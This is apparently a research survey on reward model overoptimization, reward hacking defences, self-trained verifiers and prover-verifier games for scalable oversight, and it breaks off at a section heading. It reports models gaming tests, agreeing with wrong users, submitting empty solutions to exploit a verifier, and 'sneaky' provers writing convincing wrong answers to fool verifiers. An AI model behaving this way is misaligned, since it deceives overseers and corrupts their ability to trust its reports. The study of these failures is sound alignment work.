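The proxy's score rises throughout the table, but true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A better proxy with half the $\beta$ would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million samples instead of 147. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, true quality also rises and then falls, peaking at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

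Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real, and more optimisation never makes things worse. The observed decline means that real reward models' errors break these assumptions, for instance because they are larger for unusual outputs.

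In the same study, training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A generator with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about capability gaps, but it rests on two sizes of a 2020 model family. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

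### What later work confirmed and changed

Some newer methods train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so removing the reward model evidently does not prevent overoptimization. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true answer quality.

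Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy.

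Because of the logarithm, quality improves slowly as labels are added. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best attainable score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. If the ceiling is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase raises it by about 40%. But the theorem assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Labelling a generator's newest outputs and retraining on them is adaptive collection, so it might improve quality more per label than their law allows.

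True quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that also describes steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A reward model that scores every answer exactly one point too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), however, a model trained on legal reasoning declined early. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. Over all 476 steps, its answers became longer and gained citations and legal phrases, and its accuracy on a larger set fell by 43 percentage points.

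Retraining is not the only remedy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and change how much the generator learns from each score. They assume that reward hacking often begins when an error in the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of its group's average, so that training makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely. For each answer $j$ they compute

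$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert},$$

where $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's mean representation. $\Delta_j$ is the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the answer across the average. Answers with a small $\Delta_j$ get less weight, or can even count in the opposite direction.

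This method outperformed the alternatives in most of their tests, but when a reward model is wrong by a wide margin, $\Delta_j$ is large and the error keeps its full weight. Averaging several reward models has a similar limit. Ono and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that generators still exploit misleading features on which all the models agree. Correcting such errors requires a new source of information.

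### Updating a verifier without an answer key

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* tested retraining where no such source seems to exist. Its subject is *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which a language model trains on problems that come without answers. The basic version of the method samples many answers to a problem and rewards the most common one. The paper adds a verifier, which is the same network with a different prompt. For each problem, the model writes 64 answers, and the next step depends on how many of them agree:

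- If at least 60% agree, the most common answer counts as correct. The model trains on it both as generator and as verifier.
- If 40% to 60% agree, the most common answer still counts as correct, but only the generator trains on it.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the five leading answers, eight times each, by substituting them back into the problem. Among the answers that pass more than half of their checks, the most common one becomes the label for both roles. If none passes, the system skips the problem.

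A frozen verifier's error rate climbed above 0.35 as the generator improved. When the verifier was updated jointly with the generator, its error rate fell to a level the paper calls negligible. But only about 70% of the system's labels were correct late in training. If the error rate measures disagreement with these labels, a verifier could reach zero by learning to repeat the system's mistakes.

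Benchmark results are better evidence, since benchmarks have answer keys. These are the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition:

| Training | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Majority vote alone | 3.3% |
| Full method, verifier frozen | 9.8% |
| Full method, verifier updated | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | 22.5% |

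The competition has only 30 problems, but updating the verifier also helped on the other four benchmarks in this comparison. Some of the full method's gain over majority voting comes from a bonus it gives the generator for varying the length of its correct answers. Without this bonus, it solved 13.5%.

### A solver and verifier that find easy rewards

Correct labels do not by themselves make joint training safe. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one 4-billion-parameter network both to write programs and to judge them. They had 24,000 programming problems with software tests, so they always knew which programs were right. As verifier, the network read two of its own programs for the same problem and gave each a score, which the researchers converted to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct program and $y = 0$ for an incorrect one, the verifier's reward was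 the average over the two programs of

$$1 - |v - y| \quad \text{if } |v - y| \leq 0.2, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse. Without it, a score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. A verifier that cannot yet tell right programs from wrong ones would earn the same on average by guessing confidently, but with more risk, so it can settle on 0.5 for everything and stop being useful. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a confident guess still earns 0.5 on average.

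The second collapse, in which the network submits empty solutions, involves both roles. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network solves a hard problem 10% of the time and earns an average of 0.6 for judging its attempts. If the two rewards count equally, the total is 0.7. If it submits empty programs instead, it earns nothing for solving but almost 1 for judging, so its total reward goes up.

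Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. A network that writes only empty programs then has no pairs to judge and earns no reward for judging. But when a problem is beyond the network's ability, all its programs are wrong, so the rule excludes them from the verifier's training. The verifier may therefore be weakest on these problems, where people would most need it to reject every program.

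To test whether the verifier needs fresh outputs, the researchers trained a second network whose verifier judged programs that the original model had written before training began. The labels were equally reliable in both cases. When each network chose the best of its own programs, the one trained on fresh outputs did better on all three benchmarks. An evaluator can therefore fall behind even if all its labels are correct, because they describe the outputs of an earlier generator.

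In this experiment, the generator's reward came from the software tests throughout, so making the verifier accept a wrong program would not have increased it. The experiment therefore does not show that a co-trained verifier resists exploitation.

### An auditor that trains against a hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds the search for exploits into the method. It keeps the original reward model frozen and trains two other models. The *hacker* is a language model trained to find responses with a high reward. The *auditor* is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response as input and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good. The hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of $\log A$, so it does best with responses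 that both the reward model and the auditor rate highly.

The auditor's examples of good responses are ones that people preferred in the original data and that also passed a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good. The researchers therefore rate each one by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how much the response outscores the one that people preferred. $C$ is close to 1 if, in the reward model's representation, the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. A response with a high $S$ has gained a lot of reward in an unusual way, and the auditor learns to treat it as an exploit.

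After an initial phase, the auditor updates only when the hacker is succeeding in deceiving it. It also trains on stored examples that it still misses, so that old exploits do not start working again. When this game is over, the researchers freeze the auditor. They then train a new generator, starting from the same language model as the hacker, on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

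In one test, the auditor gave good responses an average score of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21, although the reward model scored the two groups almost the same. With $\gamma = 2$, a response scoring 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one scoring 0.21 keeps about 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit, each with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the exploits: agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing code to game the tests.

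| Source of the reward | Agrees with wrong users | Games the tests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Reward model retrained on examples that divide an ensemble | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Original reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

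The fourth row is the closest test of whether retraining prevents exploitation. Retraining the reward model once, on outputs from a policy that had searched for its errors, removed a large part of the exploitation, though a large part remained. It also lowered helpfulness by almost nine points.

The auditor and the retrained reward model are both frozen during the final training, so the comparison shows that the auditor is the better fixed defence. Beigi and colleagues attribute its advantage to continuous monitoring, and call the retrained reward model a one-time fix that the generator can eventually get around. The advantage may instead come from the auditor's many rounds of training in the game, or from its use of representations that the reward model reduces to a single score. An auditor that kept learning during the final training might do better still, but the researchers froze it because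 updating it might make that training unstable.

Exploitation spread between tasks more readily than the defence did. A hacker rewarded only for gaming code also agreed with wrong users more often (58.7% of cases, compared with 36.2%). An auditor trained on agreement with wrong users could detect padded answers, and one trained on padded answers could detect agreement with wrong users, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random good response above a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance.) Transfer between either of these tasks and code was weaker, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. In the final training, an auditor that had seen only agreement with wrong users reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. An auditor trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on each as a specialised one, so training on many tasks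 may be the practical answer, but it helps only with kinds of exploit that someone has thought to include.

### Reward models trained on damaged text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist manipulation without using a second language model as the opponent. Their method is based on the rule that damaging a response should never raise its score. During training, a program scrambles a response's characters or words, replaces words that the reward model is sensitive to, or inserts unrelated sentences. The reward model is penalized whenever the altered version outscores the original. The researchers also added small disturbances directly to the numerical representation of the text.

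They then attacked the finished models, editing a rejected response for up to 512 rounds to try to make it outscore the preferred one. Each row below shows one kind of attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Attack | Success against the ordinary model | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Replacements guided by the model's own gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
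| Replacements that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

An inserted-sentence attack succeeds if it raises the preferred response's score at all. The training did not include replacements that fit the context, and resistance to them improved mainly in that the attack needed more edits, an average of 83 instead of 49. Resistance also carried over unevenly among the attacks that the training did include. Disturbing the numerical representation, a common way of making models more robust, did not reliably protect against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method was perfectly robust against any attack.

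The hardened reward model gave a modest benefit in reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained against it stayed closer to its starting point than one trained against the ordinary reward model. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the first generator's answers in 46.1% of comparisons and the second's in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Accuracy on standard tests of reward models hardly changed, at 62.9% after the adversarial training and 63.3% without it, so it would not have been possible to tell from those tests which reward model was safer to train against.

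### What supplied the new information

Each of these evaluators learned something that its first version did not contain, and the sources were quite different.

| Work | Evaluator while the generator trained | Source of the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* | Kept learning | The model's majority votes and its own checks |
| Singh and colleagues | Kept learning, but did not reward the generator | Software tests |
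| Beigi and colleagues | Frozen after the game with the hacker | Stored human preferences and a rule for suspicious rewards |
| Tamber and colleagues | Frozen after adversarial training | Stored human preferences and a rule about damaged text |

None of the four experiments collected new human judgements while the generator trained. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017 with simulated robots and video games, where people could judge a clip in seconds. The four experiments therefore don't show how well a reward model would resist exploitation if people kept labelling a modern generator's newest answers. Gao and colleagues' result on repeated data gives some reason to expect that new labels would help more than further training on old ones.

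Software tests are the best of these sources where they exist, because a program passes or fails them regardless of how highly the models rate it. Tests also made Singh and colleagues' second remedy possible, since selecting pairs with at least one correct program requires knowing which programs are correct. Rules such as "damage must not raise the score" take little effort to apply and can generate any number of labels, but they cover only the faults that someone has written into them, and they can be wrong. A response that is better than anything in the human data would also earn an unusually high reward, so Beigi and colleagues' rule might label it an exploit.

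Labels that a model makes for itself carry the greatest risk. Suppose that every answer to a problem is either right or one particular wrong answer, and that the label is the majority vote of 64 independent answers from the model. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is right about 95% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 5% of the time. Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, so it helps on problems the model usually gets right and does harm on those it usually gets wrong.

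Training then makes the harm permanent. Take a problem on which 65% of the answers share the same mistake:

1. The vote labels the mistake as correct.
2. The generator trains on this label and makes the mistake more often, say 90% of the time.
3. The verifier trains on the same label and learns to accept the mistake and reject the right answer.
4. In the next round, the vote is more lopsided and the verifier agrees with it.

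The answers are more consistent and the verifier's verdicts match the labels, so every measure inside the system has improved. But a frozen verifier that initially rejected the mistake would at least have kept rejecting it.

This seems to have happened in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* under majority voting alone. Late in training, only about 40% of the rewards were correct. According to the paper, the model had turned uncertain guesses into confident, shared errors. The image verifier that learned from its own labels in an earlier experiment also came to agree less with outside judges.

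The updated verifier in the same paper avoided the worst of this because it did more than count votes. It could also substitute an answer back into the equation, which exposes a popular wrong answer if the model calculates correctly. Labels that models generate themselves can therefore add information when the task has a way to check answers. Questions about what people want have no such check, because no calculation on the models' outputs can reveal a preference that the models have not already learned.

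Even in mathematics, the system checked answers before labelling them only when fewer than 40% agreed. The mistake in the example had 65% agreement, so it would have gone unchecked into the training data of both the generator and the verifier. Catching it would require outside labels for problems on which the model's answers already agree.

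## Can a much smaller verifier hold its own against a stronger prover?

An answer key supplies outside labels, but it doesn't ensure that a verifier was trained on the mistakes most likely to fool it. A *prover-verifier game* searches for those mistakes by training a strong generator, the *prover*, to write both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones, and a much smaller verifier to tell them apart. The small verifier stands in for people, who may have to check the work of systems more capable than they are. The method therefore aims to produce both a prover whose solutions are easy to check and a verifier that is hard to fool.

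### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, each image was a grid of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover could suggest where to look. The verifier earned reward for answering correctly, while the prover earned reward for getting the verifier to answer "blue", whether or not that was true.

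The prover learned to send the position of the plus if it was blue, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to look there and accept only if it found a real blue plus. A protocol like this is *complete* if some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is "yes". It is *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier when the right answer is "no".

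To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised individual messages directly. These attacks almost never fooled the verifier, but they always fooled a second verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover. The cooperative pair had been accurate during training, so accuracy alone would not have shown which verifier was safe.

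### Why the verifier has to move first

In game theory, a *Stackelberg equilibrium* arises when one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that serves it best, given that the other player will respond as well as possible. For the models here, committing to a strategy means fixing the network's parameters.

Anil and colleagues proved that the game goes wrong if the prover leads. Its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose that half of the right answers are "yes". If the prover's messages let the verifier be 99% sure of the truth every time, the prover's average loss is

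$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log 0.99) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\log 0.01) \approx 2.31.$$

If the prover sends the same message every time, a verifier that cannot solve the problems alone can only answer ½, and the prover's loss falls to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The prover therefore does best by sending no useful information, so the verifier has to guess, as the discriminator does at the end of the 2014 image game. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

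If the verifier moves first, it has to choose a rule that works whatever the prover does next. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria in this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that the verifier commits to its rule before it sees the problem. A verifier that sees the problem first can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If both players move at once, every complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so are some useless ones, such as one in which the verifier ignores all messages.

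The proof depends on narrow assumptions about the available strategies. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that when these assumptions are relaxed, a protocol at equilibrium may be unreliable, and some reliable protocols may not be equilibria. They restored the correspondence between equilibrium and reliability by having the players optimise the verifier's worst-case rather than average error.

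### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school math problems. The prover is one language model that plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In both roles it should convince the verifier, using correct solutions in the *helpful* role and wrong ones in the *sneaky* role.

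Let $h(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$. Let $c(x, z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x, z)$ be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The two properties become:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, $c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1$. The helpful solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every sneaky prover from the same family of models, $c(x, s(x)) = 0$ implies $v(x, s(x)) = 0$. The verifier rejects every wrong solution that such a prover can write.

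The verifier is rewarded for scoring both kinds of solution correctly, so it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\, c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,s(x)),\, c(x,s(x)))\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 0 only if the score equals the truth. The prover maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\, c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\, 1 - c(x,s(x)))\big].$$

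The second argument of $r$ is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning it is correct if the prover is helpful and wrong if the prover is sneaky. The reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that an equilibrium with the verifier leading is equivalent to completeness and soundness. For the main step of the proof, suppose the verifier gives a wrong solution a score of 0.3. A sneaky prover that responds as well as possible will write that solution, or one with a higher score, and the verifier will have a positive loss. A verifier that scores every solution correctly has a loss of 0, so a verifier that accounts for the prover's response would not choose the first scoring rule.

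This argument assumes that some available verifier has zero loss, that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. A verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover may be unable to reach zero loss, so the theorem does not establish whether the game works with such a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also note that neural networks are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

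### One round of the game

The researchers started with grade-school problems and added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. They gave half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same one. Each round then has three steps:

1. The verifier starts from its original parameters and trains on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, learning to score the correct one higher. The solutions come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
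2. The prover also starts from its original parameters. It trains by reinforcement learning against the verifier, which is now frozen, and the researchers assign it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. Solutions from the new prover replace part of the next verifier's training data, with the total number unchanged.

Neither model keeps its parameters between rounds, so any improvement in the verifier comes from the data. The data mixture also acts as replay. Training the prover for thousands of steps against a frozen verifier approximates the follower's best response.

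The rewards that worked best in practice depart from the theorem. Each solution's score is compared with the average for its group. A below-average solution earns −1, whatever its role. An above-average solution earns its margin over the average if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. With invented scores:

| Solution | Score minus group average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
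|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, an unconvincing correct solution gets a lower reward than a convincing wrong one. This violates the theorem's condition that solutions that fit the role must always get a higher reward than those that don't, but Kirchner and colleagues found that prioritizing convincingness made training converge better.

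They also tried a reward that respects the condition by giving a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. Under this reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise in round 5. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. Since nearly all sneaky solutions are wrong, a verifier can do well in training as a discriminator that recognises the sneaky style but has learned little about mathematics. In support of this, a very small discriminator could still tell the roles apart late in training under this reward, but was only guessing by the last round under the better one.

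### How small can the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used for its initial training, while keeping the same prover.

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable; the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed more steps in later rounds |
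| Equal | The provers solved problems well but were hard to follow; the verifier did not become more robust |

The smallest verifier may have failed because it was unable to check the solutions. The failure of the verifier that was the same size as the prover is more surprising. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, which would make those mistakes hard to train away. If so, a capability gap has one advantage for the overseer, because a very different model's errors may be harder for the prover to predict.

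They caution that poor hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) might explain both failures. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier at 1/1,000, then used it for all the other sizes. There are also no results between 1/60 and equal size, so the game could stop working anywhere in that range.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a related pattern in a toy task, where a verifier questioned a prover about whether two small networks of points had the same structure. The prover's answers helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to check it.

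### Attacking the verifier separately

During the game, the sneaky prover took longer with each round to find wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. But the two roles share a network, so training for one might have slowed the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only for the sneaky role, using three rewards: the one from the game, the alternative that respects the theorem's condition, and the verifier's score alone.

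After round 0, none of these attacks broke a verifier 1/100 the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier 1/1,000 the size remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4. Larger verifiers were harder to break in these tests, although a verifier as large as the prover did not benefit from the game. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from sets that were half correct and half wrong, so their progress did not come only from the helpful prover making fewer mistakes.

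The sneaky solutions also changed over the rounds. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives examples for one problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky solution from round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. The one from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so only a reader who compares it with the question will notice the error. When GPT-4 rated small portions of such solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds as the flaws became fewer. The worst portion still scored very low, so a strong model could still detect the remaining flaws.

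The researchers say their tests are far from complete. They did not try the standard methods of attacking language models, and an attack that failed after 8,000 steps might still succeed after 80,000.

### Rewarding only convincingness

Another experiment resembles ordinary training against a reward model, in that the prover is not assigned a role and its only reward is the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included correct and wrong solutions from the whole run. They call this *iterative Goodharting*, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

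Unlike the one-time retraining that Beigi and colleagues tested, this retraining was repeated and used correct labels. The prover generally took longer to break each new verifier. Among verifiers up to 1/100 of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds of retraining before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers between roughly 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained the most from retraining. Smaller verifiers and those as large as the prover gained less.

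This robustness depended partly on the attack. When the researchers attacked the same verifiers with a sneaky prover, those from later rounds were only sometimes harder to fool. They also found no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge. A prover with a sneaky role can keep producing wrong solutions deliberately, but without that role it produces convincing mistakes only when they happen to raise its score.

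*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracked a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter verifier during training on harder mathematics. The verifier had done well on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards began to diverge sharply from GPT-4o's judgements of correctness, and training eventually collapsed.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid contractors to decide whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers told them they might not have time to read everything. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the prover. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

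OpenAI's researchers first tested a prover trained only to reach the right answer. It became much better at mathematics, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The contractors took longer to check these solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised ones. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

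The helpful prover from the game had the opposite effect. Over the rounds, it solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. No one rated clarity during training, so making the solutions easier for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check.

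The wrong solutions in the main study came from provers that were trying to be correct, so the study doesn't show how well people would do against a prover that is trying to mislead them. It also doesn't show how well they would do on problems beyond the prover's ability, because the researchers left out problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round.

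The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors, given a minute per solution, judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have produced the same decline. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this caveat. The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for iterative Goodharting come from the same pilot, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change there or created a false one.

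### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was easier to check than the prover trained only for correctness, but it solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

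Part of the legibility tax may come from the set-up. The prover's written solution was also where it worked out the answer, so training it to write readably may have limited how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They also acknowledged that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but still readable.

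Kim and Lee tested the two-model idea with open models. They trained a solver with 7 billion parameters for correctness, froze it, and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one argues for a wrong answer. They also repeated the original game with the same models, on a set of grade-school problems:

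| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Original game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |

The original game achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement here, compared with half in the OpenAI experiment. The repetition wasn't exact. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and different prompts, gave the sneaky prover the right answer, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also think that letting the prover reason before writing its proof might have reduced the tax.

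The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly fell. It is less certain that its proofs are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In their printed example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126 and gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version has almost the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. The small verifier may be able to tell them apart, but a person has to do the addition, so a proof that is easy for one checker may leave out a step another needs.

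### Harder tasks

Hammond and Adam-Day applied the game to computer programs. They took Python solutions to coding problems, had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them (typically a change of about seven characters), and asked a GPT-4o-mini verifier to find the faulty ones with help from GPT-4o provers. They trained both models for eight rounds. The verifier did better in every version of the game than when trained alone. Its accuracy improved most, by around 11%, in the versions where it could question one or two provers over several turns.

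Some of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs because it trained only on cases it had already judged correctly. When the researchers sometimes replaced its guess with the true label, its accuracy rose considerably, while the average accuracy of the games changed little. However, every game improved on its worst cases, meaning that fewer programs fooled the verifier in all ten attempts. This may matter more to an overseer than the average, since a prover needs only one exploit.

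*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) suggests that the tension between accuracy and legibility extends beyond grade-school problems. The researchers collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 existing models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the opening of each to a much smaller model, with 1 or 3.8 billion parameters, and measured how often it could finish the problem.

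Reasoning from more accurate models was somewhat less useful to the small models, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked eleventh of the 12 in usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which solved 70% and ranked first. None of these models had trained in a prover-verifier game, and they differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that training for accuracy made the reasoning harder to use. Roytburg and colleagues also included only problems that all the large models had solved. Continuing correct reasoning is different from spotting a mistake, although in mathematics and logic the first ability partly predicted the second.

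### Known answers throughout

Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answer to every training problem. They needed the answers to label the verifier's examples and to check whether a solution fitted the prover's role. Kim and Lee also used an answer key, and Hammond and Adam-Day knew which programs contained a bug.

An answer key is enough to check whether a solution is correct, so the game is useful only if the verifier's robustness and the prover's clarity carry over to problems without known answers. The OpenAI experiment used different problems for training and testing, but all of them were grade-school mathematics with fairly standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on many kinds of problems with known answers could help on kinds without them, but they did not test this.

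They suggest that when trusted answers are missing, the verifier might rely on signals such as how consistent a model's answers are. Majority voting is one such signal. In a prover-verifier game, it would carry the same risk as in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, that both models learn to treat a common mistake as correct.

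## How do the odds of successful oversight change as the capability gap grows?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the capability gap by changing the size of a verifier that trained with its prover. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead had existing models play oversight games against one another and fitted formulas to the results. (*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.) They used the formulas to estimate how often a weak overseer would succeed against a much stronger model, and whether a chain of increasingly strong overseers would do better.

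### Two ratings for every model

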